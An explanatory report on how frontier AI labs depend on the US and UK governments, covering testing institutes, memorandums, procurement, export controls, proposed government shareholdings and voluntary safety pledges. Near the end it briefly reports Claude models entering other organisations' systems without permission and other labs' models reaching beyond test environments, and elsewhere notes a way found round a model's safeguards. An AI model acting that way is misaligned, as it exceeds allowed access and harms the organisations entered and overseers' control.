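# Independence of frontier AI labs from government and its effect on safety oversight

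## What does it mean for an AI lab to be independent of government?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI), and most are based in the United States. All of them are subject to ordinary law, so none is strictly independent of government. The open questions are how much labs and governments now depend on each other, and whether anyone can still check the labs' models for danger without favouring either.

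### Customer, promoter, tester, regulator

A government can buy a lab's models and promote the lab by removing rules that hinder it or backing it against foreign rivals. It can also test the lab's models for dangers and regulate the lab by setting binding rules and penalising breaches.

One government often does several of these things at once, sometimes in a single document. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for testing AI models but not for regulating them. In it, Trump credited America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation, but added that advanced AI raises new national security concerns that federal agencies must handle together. The order invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models. Some officials had earlier likened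 the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. But the final text describes the scheme as voluntary and rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

Government buying and testing of AI also overlap. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, has an agreement with the government's AI testing center for help evaluating AI at the point of purchase, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Britain, the government's February 2025 press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both a new name for the country's AI testing body and a partnership with Anthropic, a lab whose models that body tests. In the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked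 forward to exploring how its assistant Claude could help government agencies.

### The American and British testing bodies

These bodies mainly carry out model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation might test whether the model would deceive the people running it or help an attacker make a chemical weapon. When an outside body does this before the public can use the model, it is called pre-deployment testing. A safety framework is a lab's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.

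Britain's prime minister announced an AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) on 26 October 2023 (Donelan (2023), *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute grew out of a four-month-old taskforce and opened on 2 November, at the close of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. In the UK government's release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the institute. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

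The Commerce Department announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same week, on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023), and placed it inside NIST, the department's standards agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had too long been used as cover for "censorship and regulations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

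The center got its third name in autumn 2026. President Trump told technology leaders that the government would officially rename artificial intelligence, as IANS reported in *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Musk said that SpaceXAI would change its name too, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The center's 2025 and 2026 lists of duties match almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 abbreviation, CAISI, remains handier.

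### Whether the lab is independent, and whether its overseer is

A lab's independence from government is often confused with the independence of its safety oversight. The lab's own independence depends on how much it sells to the state, what favours it receives, and whether it could refuse a government request. Safety oversight is the checking of a model's risks by someone other than its developers. It is independent only if the people doing the checking are free of political interests and cannot be steered by the lab or anyone with a stake in the lab's success.

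Whether a lab is independent of government and whether its safety testers are independent are separate questions. A lab could earn a large share of its revenue from government and still be tested by people whom ministers cannot pressure, while the testers of a lab with no public contracts could depend on it for access and hope to work there. Britain's 2025 agreement with Anthropic is evidence of a tie between a lab and a government, but showing that UK AISI went easier on Anthropic's models would require separate evidence.

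Five tests help with the question about the overseer:

- Who appoints it? A new CAISI director lost the job within days in April 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- Who pays it? CAISI receives $10 million a year in public money, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.
- What can it see? CAISI can examine unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only under agreements with the companies, which Axios described in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
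- What may it publish? In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.
- What can it stop? UK AISI has no say over whether a lab releases a model.

Because CAISI is publicly funded, it doesn't depend on the labs for money, but it is exposed to whoever writes the federal budget. Car safety, which ABC News used as a comparison, has a stronger arrangement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes the cars itself, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISI also runs tests, but it needs the labs' consent to test their unreleased models, and the standards it helps write are voluntary.

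### Capture, cooperation and interference

Regulatory capture is the shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) adds two conditions that casual users of the term tend to drop. The shift must be consistent or repeated, and it must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry can therefore benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator, since the benefit may come from luck, a regulator's mistake, or a rule that serves everyone.

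They ask anyone who alleges capture to give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to explain much of it. Few allegations meet this standard. Defining the public interest is difficult, and Carpenter suggests in a ProMarket article that one way is to infer it from the statutes an agency serves. That works poorly for CAISI, because its original tasks came from a presidential order and a Commerce Department announcement, and another administration could rewrite them.

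CAISI's stated purpose changed from "safety" to "innovation" in 2025, a direction companies might like, but it is much harder to show that the labs caused the change. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is some evidence against the labs' having caused the change, but it proves little either way, because a lab might also want a weak tester to survive. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, used similar reasoning in 1892 when he advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission. The commission, he argued, satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Writers have cited his letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

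Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. If they are right, evidence that labs have some influence over a testing body is a reason to repair it, but not by itself a reason to close it.

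AI may be especially prone to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast technical change, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few hands as reasons. Capture doesn't require bribery. A law article, *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribes and promises of a later job as corruption, and uses "capture" for something short of both corruption and outright control. Groups outside the regulated industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, warns that AI threatens the economic interests of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, any of whom might press such a regulator to protect them.

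Ordinary cooperation looks similar from outside. Testers need the labs' models, some of their technical help and a good deal of their trust, so meetings and signed agreements are what one would expect of a tester doing its job. Cooperation shades into capture when the company starts to shape what the tester looks for or reports, and does so repeatedly, at the public's expense. (Strictly speaking, neither CAISI nor UK AISI regulates anyone. What a company could bend is their findings and voluntary standards, on which later rules may rest.)

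Political interference is pressure from officials, whatever the companies want. Elected governments may properly decide what a public body works on, as Britain did openly when it took bias off UK AISI's list, but not change or bury its results. A tester that is independent of companies can still face political pressure, and political and industry influence can also occur together. After CAISI staff received a request in 2026 to report informally to a White House office, critics told the Associated Press that they feared both politicised decisions and findings softened to suit the technology industry.

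### Too close, or too free

Many critics think labs and governments are already too close. A government that relies on its AI companies for growth, military strength or national prestige has reasons to dislike a damaging test result, and its own testers know this. CAISI's duties illustrate the conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center evaluates models for risks to national security, serves as industry's main point of contact in government, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. One employee could find a serious flaw in an American model while a colleague argues against foreign regulation of the company that made it.

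Britain initially kept AI testing more separate from efforts to promote AI. When UK AISI opened, the technology department's policy teams remained responsible for finding new public uses for AI and building up British capability, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Since July 2026, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AI strategy, AI adoption across the public sector and UK AISI. The contrast is limited because a single technology secretary answered for both sides of the earlier split, but the testers now work for the department that leads on getting the civil service to use AI.

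The opposite fear is that a lab independent of government answers to nobody. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for UK AISI, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". It said that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies and that no outsider could verify the results. Such a lab chooses the tests, marks them and decides what to release. US policy has still relied on the companies' good faith. In September 2026 Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation", with the Justice Department and the FBI to deal with wrongdoing. Six companies signed a voluntary safety pact that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and his administration has not said how it will monitor it.

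People who hold this second view see closeness to government partly as a resource. Some evaluations need classified knowledge about weapons, which only governments have. Some observers also argue that moving CAISI nearer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money, and with a budget of $10 million a year it would benefit from both. The two sides disagree largely about whether a tester's loyalty to a government that wants its labs to win does more damage than a tester's ignorance of what the labs have built. The evidence about ignorance is fairly direct, since in 2023 outsiders could not check the labs' results at all. Evidence that loyalty has changed a particular finding is much harder to get, partly because there is little to compare when a tester has stopped publishing.

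Private auditors would make oversight less dependent on government, though not necessarily less dependent on the labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent third parties conduct the audits, with public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits. Many of the experts qualified to do the auditing own shares in frontier AI companies, so conflicts of interest would be common.

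## What do labs get from governments, and what do they promise in return?

Apart from military contracts, governments give frontier labs customers, publicity, faster permits and help with selling abroad. Officials have also discussed guaranteeing the labs' borrowing and taking shares in them. In return, the labs offer cheap software, engineers' time and, in Britain, access to their models for testing. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the few that are binding have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

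### Britain's three memorandums

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memorandums of understanding with three labs in 2025. Such a memorandum sets out what two parties intend to do, usually without creating legal duties, and all three include the words "voluntary, not legally binding".

The first of these agreements was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed on 13 February, the day before UK AISI took its new name. They agreed to explore how AI could help citizens find government information and services online. Anthropic would also share insights from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models at work. On safety, the two sides undertook to "continue their research collaboration" with UK AISI on the capabilities and security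 risks of AI, so Anthropic was promising to keep doing work it already did.

DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic said the project built on the memorandum. Nothing suggests the company beat its rivals unfairly, but during months of unpaid collaboration it probably learned a lot about what the department wanted.

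The July agreement with OpenAI is broader and vaguer. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to look for uses of AI across government and business, possibly including justice, defence and education. They might also explore a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government eases planning and power connections for data centres. They agreed to work together on understanding and reducing security risks, but specifics such as a new programme for sharing technical information are listed only as things this work "may include". According to DSIT, civil servants were already using a tool called Consult, powered by OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sort the public's responses to government consultations.

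Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the deal nebulous and noted that Britain could still take a better offer from Anthropic. It also raised the concern that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools may favour the company in policy decisions. That could happen without a binding contract, since habit and the cost of switching would be enough.

Google DeepMind made the firmest safety promise of the three. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in December and lasting 36 months, the company gives UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also shares information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The rest of the deal is commercial or scientific. It covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of Gemini built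 around England's school curriculum, and priority access for British scientists to research tools such as AlphaGenome.

DSIT took some care over conflicts of interest in this last agreement. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind when it competes for contracts, neither side promises money, and neither intends to create a conflict of interest in future purchasing. The agreement has no similar clause about testing, even though DSIT at that time both ran UK AISI and promoted the company's products.

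The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also signed its own research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data, joint publications and joint work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Testers learn a lot from such work, and some of it would be hard to do from outside, but it also makes them co-authors with people whose models they are supposed to judge.

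The memorandums help with one of the five tests of an overseer's independence, namely what UK AISI can see. None of them gives it a right to publish its findings or obliges a lab to delay or change a model. A lab could withdraw the access without breaking any law. Anthropic has since signed the same kind of memorandum with the Australian Government (2026), in April 2026, which also records a "shared understanding and intent".

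### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI offers governments a standard partnership called OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025. It helps a government build domestic data centres, supplies a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and helps raise a fund for start-ups. In return, the country invests in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic" AI and said it would coordinate the deals with the US government.

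The first deal was with the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. OpenAI and its partners, including Emirati company G42 and American companies Oracle and Nvidia, announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirates agreed to match the project with investment in US data centres. OpenAI gained computing capacity, a foreign market and a source of capital, and the Emirates gained advanced chips located in the country.

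The deal also needed approval from the US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of the most advanced chips. In November 2025 the department approved large sales to G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements. Those conditions are meant to keep unauthorized users from getting the chips, and they have little bearing on whether the models running on them are safe. The Commerce Department also houses CAISI, so the same department tests OpenAI's models and decides whether OpenAI's foreign partners can get the chips to run them.

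Official agreements between allies also combine export promotion with model testing. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, the two governments promise to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". The same list of aims includes staff exchanges between CAISI and UK AISI and joint work on best practice for measuring what models can do.

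### Federal licences, laboratories and building sites

In August 2025 the General Services Administration began signing up labs under OneGov, its programme for buying software on behalf of all agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants for $1 per agency for a year, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. These prices bring in negligible revenue, but they introduce a very large workforce to a lab's product, and an agency that has built its routines around one assistant may be willing to pay full price later. The low prices also mean that an agency has little to lose by dropping the product. About six months after Anthropic's offer, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models because of a dispute over military use, Fortune (2026) reported.

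The US government sets one condition on how the models it buys must behave. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build in partisan judgements. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for removing its system. These terms give the rule more force than anything in the British memorandums. The accuracy requirement has some value for safety, but the rule doesn't cover whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could evade its operators' control.

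Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a science programme, in November 2025. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The AI labs supply models and engineering help, and in exchange they work with leading scientists on hard problems. Some of the national laboratories design nuclear weapons and have the classified knowledge that certain safety evaluations require, so a national laboratory can be both an AI lab's research partner and the evaluator of its models.

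The US government asks even less of labs in return for help with construction and exports. On 23 July 2025, the day of the "unbiased AI" order, Trump also signed orders to speed up federal permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI, from chips to models. Neither order requires labs to submit their models for safety testing. When Trump announced the White House Accord in September 2026, he also renewed his support for data centre construction. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) quoted him telling communities that opposing data centres made sense only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor". The accord has no penalties, and there is no evidence that it and his support for data centres were exchanged for each other.

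### Loan guarantees and the antitrust waiver

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure, meaning that taxpayers would cover lenders' losses if a borrower failed. The reaction was hostile. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, and Friar and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said that the company was not seeking a guarantee for its data centres. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees with the government to speed up construction (The Statesman, *Explained*, 2026), but said those talks concerned chip factories.

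A government guarantee would matter for oversight even if nobody ever called on it, because if an official blocked a model and its developer then ran short of cash, the government would have to cover the shortfall.

The request for an antitrust waiver is different, because its stated purpose is safety. Competition law bars rivals from agreeing to limit production, so it is legally risky for labs to agree to slow down. In 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

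Whether or not the lawsuit has merit, it makes Amodei's worry look reasonable. But an antitrust waiver could also protect an ordinary cartel, in which a few companies hold back products and keep prices up. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance would also leave less room for favouritism, since an administration could refuse a waiver to a lab it dislikes.

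### Government shareholdings

Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government might own part of the AI companies. OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

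By July OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. The talks were at an early stage, no other lab had agreed to join, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

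The administration had already taken shares in other technology companies. It converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake in August 2025, and in 2026 it agreed to give nine quantum computing companies $2 billion in return for equity. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observed that federal money that once came without ownership conditions now often carries them.

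Supporters of such deals want the public to share in the profits of companies that may take their jobs, and they can point to Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) identified a conflict of interest for safety oversight: the government would have a financial stake in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% holding would lose about $4 billion, roughly 400 times CAISI's annual budget. Spreading the stakes across all the labs would give officials less reason to favour one of them but more reason to protect the whole industry.

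Taxes also give a government an interest in companies' profits, so the conflict isn't entirely new. But a share price, unlike tax receipts, rises and falls visibly with each decision about a model. Some critics would prefer taxes for that sort of reason, or because they distrust the motive for the offer. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the labs may be seeking insurance against regulation. Quartz raised the concern that allies might question whether an American lab so close to its government can act independently, as Washington did with the Chinese company Huawei.

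No such deal had gone through when Hornstein wrote *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, which predicts that public pension plans will profit from AI shares long before any national fund does. But foreign governments already own part of Anthropic. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists GIC and Temasek, both owned by Singapore's government, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, among the investors in the company's $30 billion funding round of February 2026. The Qatar Investment Authority had joined an earlier round. These are minority investments, and none of those governments tests or regulates Anthropic in the United States, so the conflict of interest is weaker than it would be if the US government owned a stake.

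The table sets out the exchanges, including those that labs have only proposed.

| Exchange | Government gives | Lab gives | Binding? | Safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | A place to try out public services | Tools, expertise, usage data | No | Continued research with UK AISI |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible public uses and data centre sites | Help with adoption, possible investment | No | Joint work on risks; details "may" follow |
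| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | A role in public services and science | Engineering help, research tools | No | Priority model access for UK AISI |
| OpenAI for Countries, UAE | Site and investment; US chip licences | Computing capacity, ChatGPT | Commercial contracts and licence conditions | Security of the chips |
| OneGov, August 2025 | Access to federal agencies | Licences at $1 or less | Yes, for a limited term | Data security |
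| "Unbiased AI" rules, July 2025 | Eligibility for federal contracts | Models that meet two principles | Yes, by contract | Accuracy, but not dangerous capabilities |
| Genesis Mission, December 2025 | Work with national laboratories | Models and engineering help | Mostly statements of intent | Not its purpose |
| Permit and export orders, July 2025 | Faster permits, promotion abroad | Nothing specific | On agencies only | No model testing |
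| Loan guarantees | Cheaper borrowing | Construction in the US | Discussed only | None |
| Public wealth fund | No stated return | 5% of shares | Proposed only | None |
| Antitrust waiver | Legal cover for joint talks | Cooperation on safety | Requested only | Its stated purpose |

### How much do the labs depend on government?

Anthropic depends very little on government for revenue. Its executives gave a federal court figures for its public-sector business in March 2026, when the company was challenging the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. They expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers that year and put existing and expected Defense Department contracts at more than $150 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

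Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If the last quarter only matches the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the expected $500 million of public-sector business would be about 1% of that. The share looked bigger when the dispute began, at between 5% and 6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025. Both percentages are rough, because they compare a forecast of recurring contracts with total sales, and the blacklisting probably reduced what Anthropic earned from government.

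By comparison, Palantir, a data company that has long worked for the military, earned about 54% of its 2025 revenue from government contracts, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. Anthropic relies far more on other technology companies. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its share prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The 1% estimate may not apply to every lab, since Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, also sells rocket launches to NASA and the Pentagon.

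The government's power over a lab extends beyond the contracts it awards, because a public dispute can frighten private customers. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", several times what the company expected to earn from the public sector. Defence contractors might drop its products to protect their own work. More than 100 other customers had already contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one financial technology firm had halved a $10 million contract. The executives had a strong incentive to stress the harm, since they were asking a judge to stop the government's actions. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, although it might have grown faster without the dispute.

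Labs also need permission to build and sell, which money can't replace. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within a year, about 140 times its expected public-sector revenue. The company can raise money without federal funding, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand. But its suppliers still need sites, grid connections and chips, and a delay to any of them could leave it unable to serve customers or train its next model. Federal officials control only part of this, since states, towns and utilities decide many of the permits and power connections.

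Export law gives Washington more direct control. On 12 June 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both worldwide, including in countries where the US government buys nothing. According to Anthropic's statement, published by MLex (2026), officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They lifted the controls at the end of the month, but at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

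This led the forecasting company FutureSearch to lower its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public before late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, mainly because Anthropic would now have to warn investors that the government could switch off its leading product at short notice. The long delay that FutureSearch feared looked less likely by 26 October, when Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly.

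Such an order can also make other labs more cautious. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue the same way. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Whether that is good for safety depends on why officials step in. A lab that expects them to act on evidence of danger has a reason to test its models more carefully, but if it expects them to punish disagreement, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the White House. The courts offer some protection against such punishment. In the blacklisting case, the ruling was mostly in Anthropic's favour (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

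## What safety pledges have labs made to governments, and have they kept them?

Labs have made three main sets of voluntary safety promises to governments: to the White House in July 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. The most detailed study of compliance found public evidence that companies had done about half of what they promised in 2023. Most of the Seoul signatories published the safety frameworks they had promised, though they differ a good deal. It is too early to judge the 2026 accord.

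OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed all three. Microsoft and Amazon signed the two earlier sets but not the accord.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test models, using both staff and outsiders | Set risk thresholds; hold back a model that cannot be kept below them | Monitor models during training and deployment |
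| Security | Protect model weights; reward outsiders who report flaws | Much the same | Keep models from hacking or entering other systems |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody; companies explain what role outsiders have, if any | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What companies publish | Capabilities, limits and safety tests | A safety framework and how they apply it | No duty reported |
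| After a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) groups the eight commitments under product safety, system security and public trust.

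For product safety, the companies promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and agreed to share what they learned about dangers with each other and with governments. For security, they promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The public trust commitments included marking AI-generated images and audio, reporting on models' limits, and using AI against problems such as climate change.

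The July version of the White House pledge applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company slightly behind the leaders could therefore sign it without its next model being covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Nobody had the job of checking compliance. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and the White House created no way for the public to learn what the companies had done about the rest. Some clauses were also too vague to check. The companies agreed "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying what would count as doing either.

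### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, and four more joined later. This group was more international than the White House one and included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The signatories accepted most of the practices on the 2023 list. Their main new promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

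Each framework was to specify the threshold at which a model's risks would become intolerable, how the company would test for it, and what the company would do if a model reached it. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. None of the 2023 commitments went that far. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep this promise while accepting more risk than a rival or the public would.

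The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in assessing risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep that promise by saying so.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies many of the labs' chips. It followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026),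 in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
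- **An internal checking team.** Its members make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This body gives a separate judgement on whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of checkers, and sees that the company acts on them.

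The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

This design resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. In accounting, though, the law requires the audit, a public body inspects the auditors, and investors can read the result. The accord has none of these safeguards. Press accounts of its text mention no danger threshold, no promise to hold back a model and no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

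Only the outside auditor could count as independent external oversight, because the checking team works for the company and directors owe it their loyalty even when they have no other tie to it. The auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, and under the accord the companies themselves are to "partner" with one. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler (2026) objected more broadly that the accord leaves the companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

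Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Courts normally enforce a constitution, whereas a company that breaks this accord risks its reputation and the president's goodwill. The president's goodwill may matter more, given what the government did to Anthropic earlier in the year. But it is a poor way to enforce a safety promise, because a president can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to safety, or keep it in place after a serious breach.

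The accord does leave open the possibility of binding rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord sets no date for doing so and no test for deciding when to do it.

The signatories and the White House differed over how much the agreement had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". He also said that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was "still under discussion", even though the agreement was supposed to have addressed them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took Sacks to mean that the work was finished.

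Outside experts were divided too. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

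Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that several signatories were already doing some of what the accord describes, or had promised to. An audit or a board committee at one of these companies would therefore be weak evidence that the accord had changed anything. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so that decision does not count as compliance with the accord.

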